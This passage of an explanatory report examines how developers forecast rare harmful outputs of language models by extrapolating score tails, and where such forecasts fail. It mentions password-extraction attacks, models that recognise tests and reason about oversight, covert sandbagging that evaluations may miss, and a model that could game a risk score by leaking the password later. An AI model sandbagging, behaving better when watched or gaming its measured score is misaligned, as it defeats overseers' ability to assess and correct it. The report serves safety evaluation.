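Schwarzer and Niekum fitted lines to up to 500 scores and extrapolated to ten times the evaluation size. For reply length, the average error followed the prediction for a straight tail, falling to zero near 80 scores and to −1.51 units at 500. For average negative log-probability, however, the error rose from 1.13 units with ten scores to 6.65 with 500, which they attribute to curvature in the tail. A developer can check for curvature by refitting the line with 20 or 50 scores. If the forecast keeps drifting after a correction for the bias from chance and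 fitting, the tail probably bends.

This check can't detect a bend that begins beyond the data. *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) quotes a warning that such extrapolation rests on "unverifiable assumptions", so its stated uncertainty is only a lower bound on the real uncertainty.

### A rare kind of query

An evaluation set can be a fair sample of deployment queries and still contain none of the riskiest kind, just as a few dozen test bars can miss the type of flaw that breaks large parts. Suppose that a fraction ε of queries belongs to a riskier kind. The probability that M evaluation queries include none of them and N deployment queries include at least one is

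(1 − ε)^M × (1 − (1 − ε)^N)

If a kind of query has a frequency ε of one in 100,000, an evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing it. A deployment of a million queries almost certainly includes it, with ten cases on average. The probability that the evaluation misses it and the deployment includes it is therefore also about 99%.

When this happens, the forecast describes only the common queries. G is the gap between the worst score of the rare kind and the worst score among the common queries, or zero if a common query is the worst. Suppose every query of the rare kind has an elicitation probability of 50% and the common queries follow the running example. G is then about 11 units, far more than the average upward bias of 2.3 units from chance and fitting. The average forecast of 13% would be much too low, although it would look cautious to a developer who knew only about the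 common queries.

The total number of failures changes less. Ten queries that each have a 50% chance of a bad output add about five failures to the eight that the common queries would produce.

Better curve fitting can't solve this problem. If two models behave identically on common queries but only one fails on the rare kind, a developer would see the same scores from both in 99% of evaluations of 1,000 queries. Any forecasting method would then give both models the same forecast, which would be wrong for at least one of them. The developer would need information from outside the evaluation set, such as a list of possible attacks to test separately.

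A generalized Pareto fit estimates the shape parameter ξ instead of setting it to zero, which can reduce the error from curvature. But it estimates ξ from the same common queries, so it leaves G unchanged.

Errors on similar cases can be used to partly correct a forecast. In Schwarzer and Niekum's password game, 0.32% of the prompts end in text that an algorithm had optimised to extract the password, so an evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, but a deployment set of 891 usually contains at least one. The original forecasts for Qwen3-0.6B were typically off by a factor of more than 50 (a mean squared error of 3.1 in squared orders of magnitude). A correction learned from 33 other passwords reduced the typical error to a factor of seven (a mean squared error of 0.7). The correction worked because the deployment sets for the other passwords had contained the same kind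 of attack, so it could not have corrected for a new kind.

In a harder version of the game, one evaluation set gave a forecast 10.1 orders of magnitude too low because three deployment prompts had far higher scores than the fitted line predicted. Schwarzer and Niekum chose this example for illustration, and its error was larger than in 199 of 200 other random splits of the same prompts. The root-mean-square error over those splits was still 5.3 orders of magnitude.

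Forecasts can also be erratic when this kind of query is just common enough to appear in some evaluation sets. If one query in 1,000 is of this kind, about 37% of evaluations of 1,000 queries contain none and another 37% contain exactly one. Suppose again that these queries have p = 50%, and that the other scores stay on the line from the running example. An evaluation with none of these queries gives a forecast of 0.6% for the worst of 10,000 queries. If one of them has the highest of the ten fitted scores, the forecast rises to about 97%. A developer who finds one score far above the rest should investigate that query before trusting a line fitted through it.

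A missing kind might also explain some of the low forecasts for the eleven models tested on WildChat, but Schwarzer and Niekum did not separate the terms in that test. They found no sign of a missing kind in the four WildChat scores above.

### When deployment queries differ from evaluation queries

If the source of queries changes after the evaluation, the forecast describes the wrong distribution. The term D is the one-in-N tail quantile of the evaluation source minus that of the deployment source. It is negative when the deployment source has riskier extreme queries.

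Jones and colleagues acknowledge that drawing evaluation queries from past usage or a beta test does not protect against later changes, such as people finding new uses for a model. Eshra and colleagues found that their estimates of tail probability varied substantially with both the source of prompts and the model.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested a large change between evaluation and deployment in the password game by drawing the evaluation prompts only from the mildest of five families of attack and the deployment prompts from the other four. No prompt in the mild family had more than a 0.7% chance of revealing the password, whereas the optimised attacks exceeded 50% for 25 of the 40 passwords. The forecasts were too low in 67 of 70 cases, and the mean squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8, which corresponds to a typical error of about 3.7 orders of magnitude.

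Schwarzer and Niekum proved that a developer can't rule out such errors by showing that the two sources are very similar overall under either of two common measures. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome. The other is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the average distance that scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

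The proof starts with an exponential distribution of evaluation scores and forms the deployment distribution by replacing a fraction 2/N of it with a copy shifted far upwards. At least one deployment query in N then scores above the start of the shifted copy, however large the shift. As N grows, the replaced fraction shrinks, so both measures of the difference between the two distributions fall towards zero even though the gap in the tail stays the same.

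For a million queries and a gap of 10 units, the KL divergence is at most about 0.00003. In the running example, this change would raise the one-in-a-million value from 5% to at least 43%. Only two queries in a million would come from the shifted copy, so a developer who compared the sources using 1,000 new deployment queries would have a 0.2% chance of seeing even one.

Blanchet and Murthy had already shown that limiting the KL divergence restricts the tail very little in general. Let S be the survival function of a reference distribution. However small the limit, some distribution within it had a tail at least as heavy as c/(log S)², where c is a constant. When S falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, this expression falls only by a factor of four. They recommend stricter measures from the Rényi family of divergences, which give more weight to large differences in the tail. With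 the Rényi divergence of order 2, for example, the worst case for a tail with shape parameter 0.2 is a tail with shape parameter 0.4.

A direct limit on the tail is more useful for forecasting. Suppose the developer can justify the claim that queries above any high score are at most ρ times as common in deployment as in the evaluation source:

S_deployment(x) ≤ ρ × S_evaluation(x)

The one-in-N value in deployment then can't exceed the one-in-ρN value of the evaluation source, so the developer can forecast for ρN queries instead of N. In the running example, if risky queries may be up to ten times as common after release (ρ = 10), the developer would use the forecast for a million queries to cover a deployment of 100,000. This raises the worst-query forecast from 2% to 5%. With ρ = 100, it would be 11%.

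This allowance covers only the change in queries, not the errors from chance and curvature. It also requires evidence about ρ. A developer with samples from both sources can compare how often each produces high scores, but only down to levels that both samples reach. The limit fails completely if deployment includes a kind of query that never occurs in the evaluation source, because no finite ρ covers it.

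### Queries that come in clusters

Even if the source of queries stays the same, queries from real users are not independent. Someone who gets a refusal may send the same request ten times, so a million queries may contain far fewer than a million separate chances to find a very risky one.

Extreme-value theory describes this with the extremal index, θ, a number between 0 and 1 that *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) credits to Leadbetter. It applies to a stationary sequence, meaning one whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. For a high score x,

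P(no query among n exceeds x) ≈ e^(−θnS(x))

For independent queries, θ is 1 and the earlier formula for the largest of n draws applies. In general, the maximum of n dependent values behaves like the maximum of θn independent ones. *Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications* (2020) explains that values above a high threshold arrive in clusters with an average size of 1/θ. This reading of θ holds under broad assumptions, though *On limiting cluster size distributions for processes of exceedances for stationary sequences* (2010) cites a counterexample.

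Suppose every user sends one query ten times. A million queries then contain only 100,000 different ones, so θ is 0.1. In the running example, the worst-query risk is 2%, but a developer who assumed independence would forecast 5%. The expected number of bad outputs doesn't change, because each attempt still has the same average probability of failure. However, the user with the worst query has about an 18% chance of getting at least one bad output in ten attempts.

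A material's strength distribution changes in a similar way when its parts affect one another. Hristopulos and colleagues propose replacing the interacting parts with a smaller number of effective independent ones. When that number is small, their model deviates from the Weibull distribution.

Clusters in the deployment set therefore make a forecast too high, but clusters in the evaluation set can make it far too low. Suppose the developer's 1,000 evaluation queries come from 100 users who each sent one query ten times. The ten highest scores may then all belong to the same query. In the running example, the highest elicitation probability among 100 different queries would typically be around 0.01%. Across the ten copies, the survival estimates fall from about one in 100 to one in 1,000 while the score stays the same, so risk appears not to rise as queries get rarer. If small measurement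 errors separate the copies enough to fit a line, the forecast stays close to 0.01% at any deployment size. The correct value for a million queries with the same pattern of retries is 2%, which is 200 times higher.

Jones and colleagues avoided this problem in their main tests by generating each query independently. A developer who uses beta-test conversations instead could keep one query per user, or group near-identical queries before ranking the scores. To allow for clusters in deployment, the developer could first find the distribution of the maximum as if the values were independent, then estimate θ and adjust for it, as in *The Extremal Index and the Maximum of a Dependent Stationary Pulse Load* (2015). A simple estimate of θ is the number of clusters above a high threshold divided by the number of values above it. If 40 high-scoring queries came from eight users, each counted as one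 cluster, θ would be about 0.2.

Similarity between queries doesn't always reduce the extremal index θ. *Some variations on the extremal index* gives the example of normally distributed sequences, which have θ = 1 even when neighbouring values are correlated, provided the correlation fades quickly enough with distance. Many users asking about the same topic therefore need not produce clusters of extreme scores.

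The extremal index also doesn't cover users who change their wording after each refusal. Their later queries come from a different distribution than their first ones, so the sequence is not stationary. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) notes that the index is difficult to define in such cases. Retries can bias the forecast even when the wording stays the same. If people with risky requests retry more often than others, those requests make up a larger share of queries than of users. A developer who keeps only one query per user would then underestimate the number of bad outputs.

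## What can a developer claim from such a forecast before release?

The strongest claim that a tail forecast could support names one behaviour, one source of queries, a number of queries and a level of confidence. In the running example, a developer might claim with 95% confidence that none of 100,000 queries from the evaluation source will have more than a 17% chance of producing the behaviour. If the developer repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh queries, a claim made this way would be true 95% of the time, under these conditions:

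- The tail stays straight to the one-in-100,000 level and somewhat beyond.
- The evaluation set includes the kinds of query that will be riskiest after release.
- Users' queries come from the same source and are independent.
- The measured elicitation probabilities are accurate, which requires a reliable judge.
- The developer does not change the model, its system prompt or its filters after the evaluation.

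### From a point estimate to an upper limit

The published method gives only a point estimate, 2% in this example. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to later work. For dangerous instructions, 34% of their worst-query forecasts were too low, so a developer who had presented each one as an upper bound would have been wrong about a third of the time.

If the tail is straight, a developer can calculate an upper limit from the same ten scores, because the chance error that Schwarzer and Niekum derived depends on the model only through the tail's slope. The developer can estimate that slope by averaging the amounts by which the nine highest scores exceed the tenth. In the running example, this gives 0.110, slightly less than the 0.125 from the fitted line, which tends to overestimate the slope.

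The 95% limit for the worst of 100,000 queries lies about 15 times this amount above the tenth-highest score. That gives −2.22 + 15 × 0.110 = −0.57, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of 17%. The multiplier of 15 allows for error in the slope, uncertainty about how rare the tenth-highest score is, and random variation in which queries users send. The multiplier increases with the number of deployment queries.

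| Deployment queries | Point forecast | 95% limit if the line were known exactly | 95% limit from ten scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 3% | 6% |
| 100,000 | 2% | 7% | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 13% | 33% |

All of these limits assume that the tail is straight, meaning that its shape parameter ξ is zero. With a ξ of 0.2, the point forecast for a million queries was 51%, already above the 33% limit. Ten scores are too few to rule out even a ξ of 0.5, and a limit that allowed for that would be practically 100%. To make a useful claim, the developer needs either far more evaluation queries or some other reason to believe that the tail is straight.

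Covering several behaviours widens the limits further. If a developer made separate 95% claims about 20 behaviours, on average one would be false. To have 95% confidence in all 20 at once, the developer would need about 99.75% confidence in each.

Aggregate risk needs a separate claim, because it depends on all the queries. To claim at most a 1% chance of any bad output in 100,000 replies, the developer must show that the average failure rate is below one in 10 million. The rule of three can show this without any assumption about the tail, but it requires 30 million trials without a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites similar work that puts binomial confidence limits on the chance that a whole conversation, drawn from a specified distribution, contains a catastrophic reply.

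### What testing alone can establish

Software engineers faced the same problem with aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

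Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a test without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, software that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for a further time t without failing. If we count queries instead of time, a clean test of 1,000 queries gives a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean, but only about a 0.1% chance that the next million will be.

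An observer can justify more confidence than the test alone supports only by starting with strong beliefs. In one published example, the software needs a median time to failure of a million hours, but the test lasts only 1,000 hours. The observer must be almost convinced before the test begins that the software meets the requirement.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether extrapolation could shorten the test. Engineers had recorded how a program's failure rate fell as they removed bugs, and the logarithm of the rate roughly followed a straight line. Extending the line suggested that the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs. But engineers can repair a bug only after seeing it cause a failure, and waiting for the 23rd bug to appear would take about 340,000 years.

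The Gumbel-tail method avoids that wait because it forecasts the current model's risk without needing any failures. It can do this because the elicitation probability is a continuous score that differs even between queries that all pass a test. Littlewood and Strigini had noted that ordinary software lacks such a measure, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than when some identifiable stress becomes too high.

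This forecast requires the developer to assume a shape for the tail. Forecasting a million queries from 1,000 means extrapolating by a factor of 1,000, as in the million-hours example, and the result depends on the assumed straight line much as it depended there on the observer's prior belief. The score also varies far less smoothly than the stress on a beam, since paraphrasing a request can change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude.

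In a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who had taken their argument as setting a fixed limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. They wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but that doubts about the test equipment and the method for recognising wrong answers then became more important. Language-model developers have the same difficulty with automated judges.

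They also recommended including doubt about the assumptions in the probability. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that all the conditions for the 17% limit hold. The assessor can then justify only about 86% confidence in the claim (0.95 × 0.90).

### What a ceramic engineer has in addition

An engineer who certifies a ceramic part also extrapolates from small samples, but can identify the type of flaw from fracture surfaces and remove weak parts with a proof test.

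A developer can look for the type of flaw by reading the highest-scoring queries. If most of them use the same trick, such as presenting the request as fiction, the developer can generate thousands more of that kind and fit the tail of their scores separately. Finding a shared trick doesn't explain why it works or rule out a rarer one. A fuller explanation would require studying the network's internals. Angell and colleagues made a start with steering experiments, in which removing one internal direction made refusals less common, but no one has yet connected such a direction to the slope of the tail.

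A proof test is harder to imitate. A developer could overload a model by sending each query far more often than users would, switching off its output filter or steering it away from refusal. If the model still behaved well, it should have a margin of safety in normal use. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that this kind of argument only works if there is an identifiable stress and the system responds to it smoothly, and software normally meets neither condition. A model that behaves well on 1,000 repetitions of one query may still fail the first time it receives another.

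All copies of a released model are also identical, so a proof test would find no weak copies to discard. The closest equivalent is probably a filter that checks every reply, as a proof test checks every part. The filter protects only against the harmful replies it catches, and an attacker can search for ones it misses.

### Attackers who adapt

Unlike the attackers in the tests by Jones and colleagues, real attackers learn from refusals. *SCARCE* (2026) objects that forecasts based only on the number of queries lack an explicit threat model. It proposes estimating the chance of a violation per conversation turn when a stated fraction of users are adversarial.

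Separating the two groups can also shorten the extrapolation. If one query in 1,000 comes from an attacker, a million queries contain about 1,000 attacks. A developer with 1,000 realistic attacks in the evaluation set would hardly need to extrapolate for that group. However, the fraction of queries that come from attackers may be hard to estimate and can change quickly.

To account for attackers who adapt, the developer could treat a whole attack as one query. An automated attacker might get 50 messages per attempt, and p would be the probability that the attempt succeeds. The developer would run the attacker from many starting points and fit the tail of the distribution of p. The forecast would cover this attacker but not a more capable one built later.

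Developers can also search for the worst queries directly. Jones and colleagues note that such a search may find failures too rare to occur in practice, or miss real ones because it explores the wrong kind of attack. Forecasting and searching have different weaknesses, so using both makes sense. If the search finds an attack that works reliably and is easy to share, a low forecast should not reassure developers.

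### Behaviours that nobody thought to score

A forecast about instructions for making a poison contains no information about, for example, deception in financial advice. A developer needs an open-ended audit to find behaviours that are not on any list. Williams and colleagues report that their automated audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. They regard this as limited evidence because it covers only one, fairly common behaviour.

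Neither the audit nor the tail forecast covers behaviours that are both rare and unexpected. The audit finds unexpected behaviours only if they are common enough to appear in a sample, and the forecast can cover rare behaviours only if someone has already defined a score for them.

### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured probabilities will be too low, and the forecast probably will be too. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Written reasoning about how it was being overseen appeared in 62–76% of samples from evaluations of misaligned behaviour and in 0.12% of real conversations.

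A developer can make tests harder for a model to recognise by drawing the evaluation queries from real use. OpenAI reports that when Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 answer real users' messages again, the model classified only about 5% of the records as tests. Artificial queries, such as those in Jones and colleagues' main experiments, may be easier to recognise.

Realistic queries would not expose a model that hides its abilities or intentions everywhere. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in 2026, acknowledges that the company would probably not catch covert sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). OpenAI also reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A confidence limit calculated from ten scores does not account for such concealment, so the developer needs separate evidence that the model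 behaves the same way in tests and in use.

### Updating the forecast after release

Jones and colleagues propose continuing to forecast while people use the model. The developer would track the highest elicitation probability among live queries, refit the line as data arrive, and estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. Because the queries would come from actual users, differences between test queries and real ones would be less of a problem. The extrapolation would also be shorter.

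In the running example, the worst-query forecast reaches 10% at about 6.6 million queries, so a developer who set 10% as the limit would plan to act before then. If the negative log-probability L of live queries were 10% lower at every level, the forecast would reach the limit at about 2.8 million queries.

More data also reduce the uncertainty. After scoring 100,000 live queries that followed the same line, the developer could lower the 95% limit for the next million from 33% to about 21%. Even perfect knowledge of the line would lower it only to 13%.

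Scoring live queries by repeated sampling would take a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries that are unlikely to score among the top ten, since only those affect the fitted line. Live updating also starts after release, which may be too late if a single failure would be catastrophic.

### Training a model to be easier to forecast

A developer can also change the model to suit the forecasting method. Schwarzer and Niekum call their version forecastability training. At each step, they randomly split a large set of scored queries into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment set. They fit the Gumbel-tail line to the small set, measure its squared error on the highest scores in the large one, and adjust the model to reduce that error.

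The error could fall because the model became more dangerous, since raising the risk of ordinary queries brings them closer to the worst ones. In a trial with a fixed split and no safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing a password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method therefore removes any part of an adjustment that would raise a query's risk score.

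They tested the training in the password game, on toxic prompts from WildChat, and in a gridworld where a simulated agent has to reach a goal while avoiding traps. Layouts with many traps are rare. The last column of the table is the square root of the reduction in squared error.

| Setting | Squared error divided by | Typical error divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Password game | about 60 | 8 |
| Gridworld | 14 | 4 |
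| WildChat, minimal change to the model | 3.2 | 1.8 |

In the password game, forecasts were typically off by a factor of less than two after forecastability training. Training the model only to lower its risk reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. In the gridworld, forecastability training and ordinary training for better performance both reduced the squared error by a factor of 15. Forecastability training did better there only when Schwarzer and Niekum also corrected the forecasts using errors from the training sets, which raised the factor to 52 for forecastability training and 26 for ordinary training.

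Part of such a gain can come from the highest scores moving closer together, which shrinks any forecast error without making the tail straighter. On WildChat, Schwarzer and Niekum limited this effect by keeping the scores near their original values and preserving their spread. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. Earlier training runs on WildChat had ruined the models' answers. Those runs lacked these limits and had a poorly placed safeguard on ordinary replies.

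Training a model to lower a score can also make the score a worse measure of risk. In the password game, the score covers only the first token of the reply, so a model could lower the score by revealing the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each model with 4 billion parameters. The original model revealed the password in 388 replies, including 170 where it appeared only after the first token, and the trained model never revealed it. This is reassuring for the game, but a harmful answer in ordinary language can take many more forms than a leaked password.

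The method also requires deployment-scale measurements for the training sets, so it is most useful to a developer who will need many forecasts for similar queries. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, and their tests on new queries covered only the kinds of queries included in training.

### Have developers used these forecasts?

As of early December 2026, no system card, safety framework or published safety case was known to rely on a fitted-tail forecast, although developers publish so many long documents that an example could have been missed. Anthropic's announcement of the work by Jones and colleagues describes the method as a way for developers to act before deployment, but does not mention any release in which the company used it.

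Developers do use forecasts of more common failures. OpenAI states that its deployment simulations have already informed decisions about releases and safeguards, but that rarer failures still require adversarial testing and separate analysis of tail risk. Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions of the simulations could sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for the oversampling, which would extend the measurements to rarer failures without assuming a tail shape.

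For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation compares the two models on failures common enough to count. For a behaviour that never appeared in 54,000 independent tasks, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate at about one in 18,000. OpenAI also added live monitoring for misalignment wherever the released model uses tools.
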